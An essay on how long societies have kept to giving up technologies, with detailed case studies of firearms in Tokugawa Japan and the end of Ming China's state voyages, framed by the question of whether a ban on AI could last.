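# How long societies have kept to giving up a technology, and whether a ban on AI after a disaster could last

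## What counts as giving up a technology

Societies sometimes stop using a technology they know how to use. Governments have closed weapons programmes and shut power stations, and professions have refused to run experiments they could easily run. Popular writers most often cite the firearms of Tokugawa Japan and the ocean voyages of Ming China, and newer lists also include the nuclear phase-outs in Europe. People worried about artificial intelligence have taken up this history because proposals to halt AI raise, on a larger scale, the old question of whether any society has given up a useful technology and how long it kept to the decision. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as giving up a technology.

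### Renunciation and what resembles it

A renunciation is a decision by a society or state to stop making or using a technology that it could make or use, as when the United States abandoned the development of biological weapons. A restriction is weaker. It limits who may use a technology, or for what, but leaves the technology in existence. For example, medical ethics boards restrict human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The boards make such trials rare, but Korzekwa (2023) counted at least 60 between 1970 and 2018 in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

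Skill can also fade without anyone deciding against the technology. Much of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and nobody has fully written down, so it can disappear when practice stops. American reactor building is a mild example. According to Korzekwa, until about 1970 the cost per kilowatt fell by a constant fraction each time nuclear capacity doubled. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, and builders learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. They mostly failed to gain skill rather than losing what they had, but the effect on later construction is similar.

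Some projects end because of cost. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of such cases by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned because of both expense and worry about risk. Other technologies never got past the planning stage. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima weapon, but nobody built it.

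The boundaries are unclear in practice, as the case of nuclear-powered aircraft shows. Their abandonment tells us a lot about a society's capacity to refuse something it wanted if the main reason was fear of a reactor crashing on a town, but it tells us nothing about that if the only reason was cost.

Some further terms describe how a decision holds or fails. A moratorium is a suspension meant to be temporary, often until stated conditions are met. A taboo is a shared sense that an act is unthinkable, and it restrains people even where no one enforces a rule. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is close to a taboo. No law explicitly forbids it, yet opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even experiments, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Erosion is the weakening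 of a renunciation through exceptions, evasion or lax enforcement while the rule still stands. Reversal is the rule's formal repeal, or the open resumption of what it forbade.

Giving up a technology does not remove the knowledge of how to make or use it. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls that people can draw from an urn but cannot put back. Giving up a technology therefore means continuing to decline it year after year, which is why duration matters so much.

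### Why duration is hard to state

A society can ban a technology, stop using it and lose the ability to resume using it at different times. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but went on developing them, so it gave them up in law but not in practice. The ability to use a technology can outlast its use by decades. AI Impacts gives the example of China's small experimental molten-salt reactor, which follows a design that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States ran from 1965 to 1969.

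Even a single measure such as "no new reactors" gives different answers depending on whether one counts from the start or the end of construction. AI Impacts asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plant until 2023, a gap of 45 years. According to a footnote, this runs from the start of construction at Shearon Harris to the end of construction at Vogtle Unit 3. Work on Vogtle began in 2013, so the gap between construction starts is 35 years. A third reactor, at Watts Bar, was started in 1973 and finished in 2016, inside the supposed 45-year gap.

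The figures for older cases are less reliable. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says Japan outlawed guns for a century, while Maas puts it at 250 years. Kelly also says Ming China went three centuries without exploration ships. AI Impacts estimates that the end of the Ming voyages delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years, but that figure measures the effect of ending the voyages and reveals little about how long any rule lasted. Neither case happened quite as these lists assume.

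Decisions still in force have no end date. Kelly searched the last thousand years for every large-scale prohibition of a technology, meaning an official ban by a nation, culture or religious group, and found about 40. He plotted how long each lasted against the year it began, and concluded that bans have become shorter as technology has sped up. But his chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban begun in 1500 could have lasted up to five centuries and still be included, while one begun in 1950 could be included only if it ended within a few decades. The recorded durations would therefore get shorter towards the present even if bans were as durable as ever.

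Counting only bans that have ended can understate how long bans last. Suppose three countries ban something in 1970. One repeals the ban after 10 years, one after 20, and the third still has it in 2026. The two repealed bans lasted 15 years on average, but the average for all three is already more than 28. Statisticians who study survival times keep the unfinished case in the sample and record it as "at least 56 years".

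AI Impacts has the opposite problem. In its post, the group says most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. But many of its examples began in the 1960s and 1970s and were still in place when the post appeared in 2023, so 50 years is roughly the minimum they will last, and nobody can yet say how much longer they will continue. The group's case list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives "to Present" as the end date for all three cases it has investigated. For nuclear power, it gives three possible start dates: 1964, when a Californian plant was cancelled; 1987, the year of an Italian referendum; and 2011, when Germany decided to shut its reactors.

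### The dispute over whether it can happen

The best-known argument that societies cannot give up particular technologies is in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) by von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped to build the hydrogen bomb. He argued that dangerous techniques are themselves useful or closely related to useful ones. He also thought the parts of technology, and the sciences underlying them, were so intertwined that holding back any one part in the long run would require ending all technological progress, so nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he cited officials' efforts to keep classified military science separate from open science, which had worked for perhaps five years. He guessed that a division between useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten years.

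Von Neumann went on to argue that a ban has to last, whereas secrecy may need to protect only a few years' lead. Because the forbidden technique has military value and is closely related to permitted ones, anyone who breaks the ban gains an advantage over those who keep it, so enforcement must be worldwide. An authority strong enough to enforce the ban worldwide could exist only if states had already settled their conflicts, and in that case the ban would hardly be what saved them. He thought the most important objection was that prohibiting invention runs against the whole ethos of the industrial age.

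He could imagine such a step only if the feared disasters had already happened and humanity had completely lost its faith in technological civilisation. But he wrote that even the disasters of recent wars had not produced that much disillusion, and that industry had recovered with particular vigour in the worst-hit areas. He also warned that feeling was an unreliable basis for abolishing war, since the revulsion that followed the First World War had not held up in a serious political crisis twenty years later.

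The weak point in this argument is the numbers. The estimates of half a decade and a decade are a well-placed insider's impressions, unsupported by any cases, and they imply that some delay is possible. The economist Matt Clancy (2024) replies in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that if transformative AI could arrive soon, several years in which safer technologies get ahead of dangerous ones might be worth a great deal. Whether von Neumann's decade counts as failure therefore depends on what people need the time for.

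Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the opposite recommendation from a rather similar starting point. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves and building them would take knowledge more than rare materials or large plants. He judged defensive shields at least as dangerous as the threats, which left "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

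Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which the United States made unilaterally and without preconditions. Joy says the reasoning was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country was safer not inventing them. International treaties followed, on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The Soviet programme weakens the example somewhat, because it meant one of the two leading powers had cheated, but the American decision was still a real renunciation by a state that could have continued.

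Joy conceded much of von Neumann's factual case. He accepted that the new technologies do not divide cleanly into commercial and military uses, and that verification (checking that parties keep an agreement) gets harder as forbidden work looks more like permitted work. He expected verification to require inspection on an unprecedented scale, with real losses of privacy, but he thought giving up the technologies was worth this. Kelly thinks no sacrifice would do more than delay a technology, because a technology banned in one place thrives in another. He calls prohibitions "in effect postponements".

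Maas tried to settle some of this by surveying the historical record. He begins with delays, some of which lasted centuries, and sorts them by cause.

| Cause of delay | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | The flying shuttle came to weaving in 1733, after five thousand years |
| Doubt about the law | English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries, in the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them |
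| Local taste | American buyers turned from electric cars to petrol ones, which they saw as more masculine and better for touring |
| Government policy | Tokugawa firearms |
| Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons programme; early Soviet intercontinental missiles |
| Earlier technical choices | Neural networks, possibly held back for decades while money and hardware favoured other approaches to AI |

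Of these six causes, only government policy fits the definition of renunciation, and its single example, the Japanese one, is disputed. The sawmills are a case of restraint that nobody chose. A separate list of deliberate abandonments is more useful for judging whether a society can refuse a technology on purpose. It includes the "death dust" radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, the Vietnam-era weather-control programmes, which treaties ended, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have undertaken or considered.

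### What the lists leave out and let in

Maas argues that even a long list is probably too short, because machines that nobody built are less well remembered than new weapons and failed treaties, and may not have been recorded at all. Also, when a state turns down a promising weapon because of risk or moral concern, later observers tend not to count this as restraint, because they assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been workable. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI systems, finds that researchers have likewise paid little attention to systems whose makers dropped them before release.

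The opposite bias is at least as troublesome. Someone looking for restraint will count technologies that nobody much wanted, because the absence of a technology looks the same whether people resisted it or had no use for it.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a definition meant to exclude such cases. A case qualifies if some actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not fall directly on that actor, such as ethical concerns or risks to strangers. The project's purpose is to learn when such concerns can overcome large concrete incentives, and so to help predict how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development. Researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking others and reading related work. They then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it, including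 how much value the actor gave up and why.

This method collects only cases in which people resisted a tempting technology, so it can't show how often they resist. Most of the list is also untested. Beyond the three cases investigated, AI Impacts names about a dozen as merely plausible. These include airships, which may have declined as much because of competition from aeroplanes as because people feared fire.

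The investigated cases may not show strong resistance to temptation, because any one actor might have gained much less from the technology than society as a whole. Korzekwa, summarising the project's own results, calls this the biggest reason for doubt. The project values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and estimates that forgoing challenge trials during the COVID-19 pandemic lost a similar sum plus 100,000 to a million lives. But any one actor's incentive could have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. Much of the gain from nuclear power would have come as better public health, spread across millions of people rather than going to the companies that build reactors. Pfizer and Moderna might have saved many lives with an earlier vaccine without selling many more doses.

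He does not dismiss them. Switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, drug companies spend billions on trials, and some public bodies exist to improve health. Still, the doubt suggests a stricter standard than the one used for most lists. A case is good evidence of renunciation when we can name someone who could build the technology, stood to profit from it, and stopped. Since nobody knows the size of either bias, there is no reason to expect the forgotten cases and the spurious ones to cancel out. A count of renunciations, whether Kelly's 40 or a longer one, is therefore a poor guide to how likely the next one is.

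### Four questions for each case

Individual histories are more use than the totals, provided one puts the same questions to each.

A disaster, a war, a moral campaign or a ruler's worry about rivals can each lead to the same decree. How long the decree lasts may depend on whether it was made out of fear or to protect somebody's power.

A society may continue to go without a technology because police and inspectors enforce the rule against it, because using it is taboo, or because nobody would profit from breaking the rule. The original reason for giving it up may be long gone. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power and of challenge trials still cite decades-old incidents, but he cannot tell whether memories of those incidents sustain the opposition or are only used to argue for it.

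How people evaded a ban shows whether it changed what they did or existed only on paper. Evasion also indicates demand for the technology. If nobody ever tried to cheat, it may not have been worth much to begin with.

A foreign threat, a shortage, a change of government or a respected insider can lead people to take up a technology they had given up. Climate scientists had largely shunned research on geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, one of the most prominent among them, published a paper on cooling the planet with aerosols. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. Opposition to outdoor experiments continued after the taboo on writing about them had ended.

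## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

In 1543 Portuguese sailors landed on Tanegashima, an island south of Kyushu, with matchlock guns, which fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. Japan was then divided among warring regional lords, the daimyo. The lord of Tanegashima bought the guns, and within a few years smiths in several towns were making copies. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) reports that one side at the Battle of Nagashino in 1575 could field 10,000 gunners, and that twenty years later the Japanese landed 40,000 in Korea. Historians have since questioned parts of this picture, such as the rotating volleys for which Nagashino is famous, but guns were certainly common in the armies that fought the last civil wars.

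Those wars mostly ended in 1600, when Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals. He became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603, and his family governed from Edo, now Tokyo, until the 1860s. According to the familiar account, the Japanese gave up guns during this period.

### Perrin's account

The familiar account of Japan giving up guns comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that after 1637, when the last large rebellion broke out, the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two hundred years and went back to the sword, spear and bow. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted in its summary of the book that no decree abolished guns. Instead, Tokugawa Ieyasu brought their manufacture and sale under his control, then ordered fewer and fewer while paying the gunsmiths whether they worked or not.

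*Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by the blogger lupusyonderboy, describes a 1607 order that moved gun and powder makers to the town of Nagahama, where a commissioner had to approve every sale and allowed almost none except to the shogun. In 1673 the government's standing order alternated between 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, and for most of the following century it was only 35 and 250. At that later rate, arming the 10,000 gunners of 1575 would have taken about seventy years. When the American naval officer John Rodgers landed on Tanegashima in 1855, it seemed to him that the islanders hardly knew how guns were used.

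The reasons Perrin gave were largely cultural. The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, had spent years mastering the sword, and a farmer with a gun and a little training could kill the best of them. An essay published by the Nippon Foundation, broadly sympathetic to the book, lists Perrin's three proposed motives: a wish to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, contempt for a Western culture of guns, Christianity and commerce, and a reputation abroad for being impossible to invade. The third differs from the others because it would have allowed the Japanese to neglect guns regardless of how they felt about them.

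Perrin had served in the Korean War and, according to the same essay, learned there that a Japanese army carrying guns had reached the Chinese border centuries before his own. By the time he wrote the book, he was thinking about nuclear weapons. Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, a magazine review that paired the book with one on nuclear war, quotes his admission that Japan was "no exact analogy" to the nuclear dilemma. Still, he thought the Japanese had shown that a society could direct progress or even stop it, contrary to the common belief that progress is beyond human control. By this reasoning, the nuclear powers could not claim to be stuck with their warheads, since one of the world's best gun-making countries had gone back to swords.

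Watt, a historian who reviewed Perrin's book when it came out, thought a long peace in a feudal society closed to foreigners was a poor basis for a general claim about controlling technology. Watt accepted Perrin's facts in making this objection, but historians of Japan later rejected many of them.

### Guns in the villages

Since the 1980s, historians working in Japanese archives have found evidence of guns in many places where Perrin's readers would expect none. Enomoto (2018) brings their findings together in English in *Giving Up the Gun?*, drawing mainly on the work of Hisashi Fujiki and Kouichi Takei.

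In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was then completing the unification of the country, ordered a "sword hunt", and popular accounts often date the disarmament from it. The first article of his ordinance required farmers to hand over swords, short swords, bows, spears, guns and any other weapons. The second mentioned only swords and short swords, and in practice officials seem to have cared mostly about those. One list of weapons seized in Kaga province has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns. Another, from 1590, has 26 guns and nearly 3,000 blades. Enomoto explains that Hideyoshi chiefly wanted to separate warriors from farmers, and the right to carry a pair of swords marked the difference. Hideyoshi apparently banned shooting in three areas near his castle, but even there people could still own guns.

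Enomoto takes gun counts for the Tokugawa period from the records of villages and domains, which were the territories of individual daimyo. These counts are even harder to reconcile with the idea that Japan had no guns.

| Place and year | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of Kumamoto, 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Parts of Kumamoto, 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto, 1687 | More than 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
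| Shiiba, 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Shiiba, 1836 | 586 | |
| Mibu, 1863 | 158 | 80 that the lord had to keep ready for the shogun in 1633 |

Matsumoto is the clearest of these cases, because farmers there had at least five times as many guns as the warriors who supposedly feared them. The Kumamoto figures weaken Perrin's account in another way, since the recorded total rose by about 500 during the years when he says the country was turning away from guns. Shiiba's rate of nearly one gun for every two households was probably well above normal, because it was mountain hunting country. The two Mibu numbers are 230 years apart and prove little.

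The strongest evidence comes from the rebellion of 1637, when an estimated 14,000 villagers rose against their lords in Shimabara and Amakusa, in the far south-west. Many of them hunted regularly and shot well, which may be one reason why a much larger government army with cannon had trouble defeating them. Most of the rebels and their families died. The lord of Karatsu, who ruled Amakusa, then took 324 guns and 1,450 swords and short swords from the few rebels left in his territory. He lost his post for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the weapons back, even though the revolt was a strong reason to disarm farmers for good.

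Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, explains that farmers wanted guns, and officials put up with them, because boar and deer ate the crops and guns could frighten or kill the animals. For much of the period people regarded a village gun as more a farm implement than a weapon. Howell's village records fit this view. In 1729 a gunsmith gave the village of Sanbagawa a receipt for repairing 35 guns, and later a farmer gave up his gun licence because his eyesight was failing. Other owners pawned their guns. One estimate puts the number in circulation at 150,000 to 200,000, but it is based on the size of the samurai population, so Howell thinks the true figure could have been far higher. Rodgers could not have generalised from whatever he saw on Tanegashima to the rest of rural Japan.

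### What the authorities controlled

Tokugawa gun policy was therefore a restriction and not a renunciation, though on some points a very strict one.

The shogunate cared most about stopping people from fighting each other. In 1610 it forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in disputes over land and water, and threatened to wipe out the whole village if they did. Enomoto cites records of villages that owned hundreds of weapons but did not fight their neighbours because they feared the government's response. Villagers also had less reason to fight, because domains now dealt with bandits and aggressive neighbours, and courts heard quarrels between villages. The rules on carrying weapons mostly concerned swords. Townspeople in Edo could carry short swords throughout the period, but in 1683 the shogunate stopped them from carrying long ones even on special occasions, though they could still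 keep them at home.

Registration came later and was less consistent. The shogunate began licensing hunters' guns around Edo in 1661, had to repeat the order in 1675, and extended gun controls to the whole country in the 1680s. Officials sorted village guns by purpose: hunting, scaring animals off crops, or, rarely, self-defence. A breakdown of what appears to be Matsumoto's 1687 count lists 1,040 guns, of which 87 were for hunting, 439 for scaring animals and 14 for self-defence. Officials confiscated the other 500. The count is evidence that farmers had plenty of guns, but also that the state could take away nearly half of them.

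Domains kept the registers and nominally owned the farmers' guns. Enomoto, following Fujiki and Takei, describes an informal agreement between lords and farmers not to shoot at each other. Farmers brought guns to protests but fired them as signals, since they usually wanted lower taxes and seldom hoped to overthrow anyone. Lords generally kept to the agreement too. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate prohibited them from firing on farmers unless the farmers used guns first, but Enomoto thinks fear of punishment was only part of the reason lords held back. A lord who shot his own villagers also risked losing his legitimacy in their eyes. Enomoto rejects the idea that lords refrained because guns were dishonourable.

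Villages handled most of the daily work of controlling guns. Villagers decided who could be trusted with one, and in one recorded case they refused to renew a man's permission because they thought him selfish, and gave the gun to somebody else. They also sealed guns that were no longer used and reported repairs so that the domain could update its register.

Getting official permission for a new gun was slow, so farmers got round these controls by buying and making "hidden guns" outside the register. Some lords cheated on a larger scale. According to a history published by MLIT, Japan's ministry of land and transport, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gun-making at Kunitomo, one of the main centres, and then set up a hidden works that made guns until the nineteenth century.

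### Peace, policy or dislike

Part of Perrin's claim holds up. Between the end of the rebellion in 1638 and the 1860s, Japanese armies hardly ever fired guns in battle, and their weapons fell far behind those of the West. Matchlocks remained the dominant firearm for more than three centuries, according to MLIT. The Japanese had known since 1643 about flintlocks, which fire with a spark instead of a burning cord, but treated them as gifts or curiosities. The Kunitomo smiths made barrels lighter and added screws to the firing mechanism, but they were still refining a sixteenth-century gun.

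Gun-making also declined, though later than Perrin's dates suggest. Smiths at Sakai, another large centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653, well after the supposed abandonment, and their output did not fall to 500 or fewer a year until around 1700. The decline across the country may have been smaller, because local smiths had taken over much of the village trade while the old centres still needed official approval for private orders. The orders placed at Nagahama are a poor measure of how many guns were made in Japan, though they reflect the shogun's demand well.

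Samurai as a class kept their guns and showed them off, so dislike of guns explains very little of this. Some no doubt resented being shot at by farmers, but warriors turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools, which produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621 and more than 200 by the end of the period. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo, and lords travelled to Edo with gunners in their processions. Tsunayoshi, the shogun who extended the gun controls nationwide, had to urge his samurai to practise archery, riding and swordsmanship as well, because they apparently liked shooting best.

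Peace is a better explanation. The historian Conrad Totman, in a review of Perrin quoted by lupusyonderboy, wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended." Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, compares Japan with Europe, where armies had also been growing and shifting towards infantry. No power ever unified Europe, so its states kept competing and improving their weapons. In Japan one side won, and the daimyo kept their domains but no longer fought one another. After the shogunate closed the country to most outsiders around 1640, they had no foreign enemies to prepare for either. Innovation in weapons could only threaten the people at the top.

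Alexander Astroth, in research quoted in the same essay, gives policy more of the credit. He argues that peace alone would not have ended gun production, and that the shogunate ended it deliberately to keep the daimyo from arming themselves. The secret works at Sendai supports him to some extent, since at least one lord evidently wanted more guns than the shogun would let him buy, even in peacetime. But the effects of peace and policy are hard to separate, because the shogunate kept the peace partly by keeping its rivals poorly armed. It also required the daimyo to leave their wives and heirs in Edo, in effect as hostages, and to spend heavily on travelling there and back.

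Morillo's evidence also helps to explain why control from above was possible. Daimyo had built large, disciplined infantry armies before guns mattered much, and the daimyo themselves bought the first muskets and issued them to these troops. Lorge (2012), in *Japan and the wars of unification*, likewise argues that political change allowed the gun to spread, and that Hideyoshi and Ieyasu then steered society against the direction in which the technology seemed to be pushing it. Perrin's larger thesis is perhaps right only in that a strong government controlled a powerful technology for a long time, and that government had already beaten everyone who might have used the technology against it.

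### How the restraint ended

The restraint weakened first at home. In the nineteenth century more people lost their land, and some of them became armed outlaws. From 1805 the shogunate issued edicts against farmers learning martial arts, and in the late 1830s it sent inspectors to look for hidden guns around Edo, who found some in 498 villages. At Sanbagawa the villagers counted 94 guns a week before the inspection, then recounted and found six more. The inspectors generally preferred to register such guns rather than punish their owners.

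Howell dates the real change to the 1840s, when anxiety about masterless samurai and other drifters led people to see village guns as weapons. By the 1860s officials were encouraging villages to form armed patrols. In 1864 Sanbagawa promised the authorities two hunters and twelve other licensed gun-owners for an armed mobilisation, so guns that had protected its crops were now intended for use against people.

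The foreign threat reappeared at about the same time. Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese officials, and Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, dates the introduction of Western gunnery and infantry tactics to the war's aftermath. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with a squadron of warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Two years later the shogunate planned to make 10,000 guns at an armoury in Edo, and gunnery teachers working under contract made 8,000 in 1861. Most of these were smoothbore muskets based on a Dutch pattern of 1845. Japanese smiths could build them without much trouble, possibly because farmers and hunters had kept gunsmiths in work through two centuries of peace.

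Such muskets were already becoming outdated. Hoya reproduces the results of a test in which twenty men fired ten shots each at a large target, once with smoothbore muskets and once with Minié rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet. At 100 yards they scored 149 hits with the muskets and 189 with the rifles. At 400 yards they scored 9 with the muskets and 105 with the rifles. In 1865 the traditional matchlock did even worse in a contest held before the lord of Satsuma, in the south-west. A master of the old gunnery and his best pupils shot at a metal plate 200 yards away, and mostly missed or left faint marks. Then an eleven-year-old boy fired an American breech-loader, which is loaded from the rear of the barrel, and sank every shot halfway into the plate.

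Japanese workshops could not make breech-loading rifles or the newer kinds of wrought-iron and steel cannon, so Japan had to import them. Making them required skills that Japan had never had, rather than skills it had lost. Western makers had developed these skills while Japan was at peace, and practice with matchlocks could not have taught them. Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki alone in 1867 and 1868.

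Other domains were equally quick. When the shogunate went to war with the domain of Choshu in 1866, thirteen years after Perry's arrival, a samurai who watched the fighting reported that the Choshu troops had new guns, took cover between shots and carried no spears. The shogunate also reorganised its army around riflemen, but it was short of money and had to let the domains rearm, even though it knew some of them were hostile. Satsuma and Choshu led the forces that overthrew it in the Boshin War of 1868–69. In 1873 the new government introduced conscription, and it soon had no need for the samurai, the hereditary warrior class that Japan had supposedly given up the gun to protect.

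### What is left of the 250-year ban

Writers on restraining AI still use the older story, and Maas, in a survey for Verfassungsblog, describes a 250-year ban, which is more than Perrin claimed. There was no general ban, and most of the guns that farmers owned were in regular use. The case is also a poor example of someone refusing a technology they stood to gain from. The shogun lost little by neglecting guns, and he benefited when his rivals had few. The lord of Sendai, who did stand to gain from guns, kept making them.

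Japan's present shortage of guns does not go back to the shoguns, though campaigners on both sides of the American gun debate have said it does. In 1872 the Meiji government, which had replaced the shogunate, required licences for military-style firearms but left hunting guns alone. Enomoto traces the modern rules to 1945, when the Allied occupation ordered the disarmament of Japanese civilians. The Japanese government at first tried to limit the order, then carried it out with house-to-house inspections. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had taken about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting guns and 898,000 Japanese swords. When the occupation ended in 1952, Japan kept the prohibition, with exceptions for licensed hunting guns and artistic swords, and it is still in force. This is a much better example than Tokugawa Japan of a society giving up most of its privately owned guns, even though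 a foreign army made the original decision.

The Tokugawa case shows restraint in the use of guns. Lords and farmers both had them but, with rare exceptions, did not use them in their quarrels for about two centuries. That is a considerable achievement, and it did not require anyone to forget how to make guns. But the restraint lasted only as long as people could do without guns as weapons. Farmers soon turned to them again when outlaws threatened their villages, as did the daimyo when foreign warships arrived.

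## The end of Ming China's state voyages

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, sent seven large fleets into the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433, and none like them afterwards. Zheng He, a palace eunuch whom the emperor trusted as an admiral, commanded most of them. The first fleet had 317 ships and more than 27,000 men, and later ones reached Arabia and East Africa. The fleets carried merchants, gifts and soldiers, who in 1411 captured a Sri Lankan ruler and took him to China. According to The China Project's *The last voyage of famed Chinese admiral Zheng He* (2022), many historians accept Ming figures of about 450 feet for the length of the largest ships, while others think they were half that long.

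The maritime ban, or *haijin*, was older than these voyages and separate from their end, though popular accounts often merge the two. The first Ming emperor introduced the ban in 1371 to stop his subjects from sailing and trading abroad privately, and the court lifted it in 1567. It was in force during all seven voyages, so it cannot have ended them. The Yongle emperor, who launched the fleets, had good reason to enforce the ban because it protected the court's own overseas trade from private traders.

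### Three cancellations

Officials got the voyages cancelled three times, and only the third cancellation lasted.

In the spring of 1421 lightning set fire to the largest hall of the new palace in Beijing, which builders had finished four months earlier. Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven and asked his officials for criticism. They criticised his wars and his spending. *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu 2023) suggests that they concentrated on the voyages because attacking his whole programme would have been too dangerous. Yongle suspended the voyages and the building of new seagoing ships, and imprisoned some of his leading critics. The suspension did not stop the sixth voyage, which he had ordered about ten weeks earlier to take foreign envoys home. That fleet returned in September 1422.

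Yongle ordered Zheng He to sea again early in 1424 but died that summer. His son, the Hongxi emperor, had won the succession with the officials' support against a brother whom the military preferred. Hongxi cancelled the voyages in his accession decree but died within a year. The next emperor, Xuande, was more like his grandfather Yongle, and in 1430 he ordered a seventh voyage. Xia Yuanji, the minister who had managed the empire's finances for three decades and strongly opposed the fleets, had just died. The ships left Nanjing in January 1431 and returned in July 1433. Xuande died in 1435 and was succeeded by the eight-year-old Zhengtong emperor, in whose name senior officials governed until 1442.

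The fleets therefore sailed under emperors who dominated the court and stopped under those who depended on officials, which is probably the best evidence for Siu's explanation of why the voyages ended.

### Who paid and who collected

In the early Ming, taxes from all over the empire went into treasuries that the palace and the government shared. Eunuchs held the keys and civil officials kept the accounts. The emperor had the final say on spending but usually consulted his officials. This arrangement worked well under the first emperor, who was as thrifty as they were.

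Yongle had much more expensive plans. After taking the throne from his nephew by force, he built a new capital at Beijing, reconstructed the Grand Canal, annexed Annam (now northern Vietnam) and led five campaigns against the Mongols. According to Siu, the fleets helped him pay for this. He put eunuchs in charge of the treasuries and the ships, and issued edicts that let the commanders draw money and goods directly from the treasuries. When the ships came home, their cargo went into stores that the eunuchs also controlled, and officials could access it only with the emperor's permission.

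Officials thus had to find money for the voyages but saw hardly any of the proceeds. To make up the difference, they took funds from disaster relief and irrigation, printed paper money and raised levies. Siu accepts that the voyages took a fairly small share of the budget. Officials worried more about the precedent, because an emperor who could spend on ships without consulting them could do the same for any other project, leaving them only to collect the taxes.

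An incident from 1436, three years after the last fleet returned, supports this account. Officials wanted three million catties (roughly 1,800 tonnes) of pepper and sappanwood, a dyewood, from the eunuch in charge at Nanjing. They could not order him to hand the goods over, so they wrote the instruction in the name of the nine-year-old emperor.

Siu's further claim, that the voyages made money, is weaker. It draws on Siu's own estimate, unpublished at the time, that the court resold pepper at a gross profit of 700 to 1,900 per cent. Gross profit on pepper does not show whether the trade covered the cost of the ships, crews and gifts to foreign rulers. But the main argument does not depend on this claim, since the officials lost by the arrangement even if the court as a whole gained.

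Some historians object that Zheng He got on well with many senior officials, and that the worst hostility between officials and eunuchs came later. This counts against personal hatred as the cause, but the two groups could still have fought over the budget without hating each other.

### Cost, ideology and the Mongols

PBS's *The legendary Chinese seafarer the West overlooks* gives the account most readers will know, in which the giant ships became too expensive, the Mongols threatened from the north, and conservative Confucian courtiers turned the government inward. In the *Editor's Preface* to a book on the early Ming navy by the historian Lo Jung-pang, Elleman asks whether the loss of Annam in 1427, the Mongol attack of 1449 and the falling value of Ming paper money also played a part.

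The dates count against several of these as the main cause. Xuande sent out the last fleet after he had lost Annam. The Mongol attack of 1449 came fourteen years after the final cancellation, and Yongle had fought the Mongols and sent out fleets in the same period. Paper money lost value under Yongle, but Siu notes that it steadied and recovered slightly under Xuande, just before the voyages ended. Siu allows that economic strain, tension with the Mongols and the decline of piracy after the 1420s may have contributed alongside the quarrel over spending.

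The role of ideology is harder to test, because the officials' principles matched their interests. Schottenhammer explains in *China's Rise and Retreat as a Maritime Power* that Confucian teaching treated commerce as an immoral pursuit of private wealth. But the officials of 1436 were willing to accept the pepper.

Fear of Heaven gave the officials a chance to oppose the voyages in 1421, but Yongle was ready to send ships out again within three years. The officials' more lasting fear was of an emperor who could spend without consulting them. Nobody seems to have feared the ships themselves. In this respect the case resembles Tokugawa Japan, where the shogun restricted guns mainly to keep his rivals weak.

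### Making the decision hard to undo

Both earlier cancellations had left the fleet intact. Its crews served as a garrison at Nanjing between voyages, so a new emperor needed only to order them out again. In 1435 the officials knew that the boy emperor would eventually rule for himself, and they began to remove the means of making another voyage. Some modern governments have similarly closed nuclear reactors partly to bind their successors.

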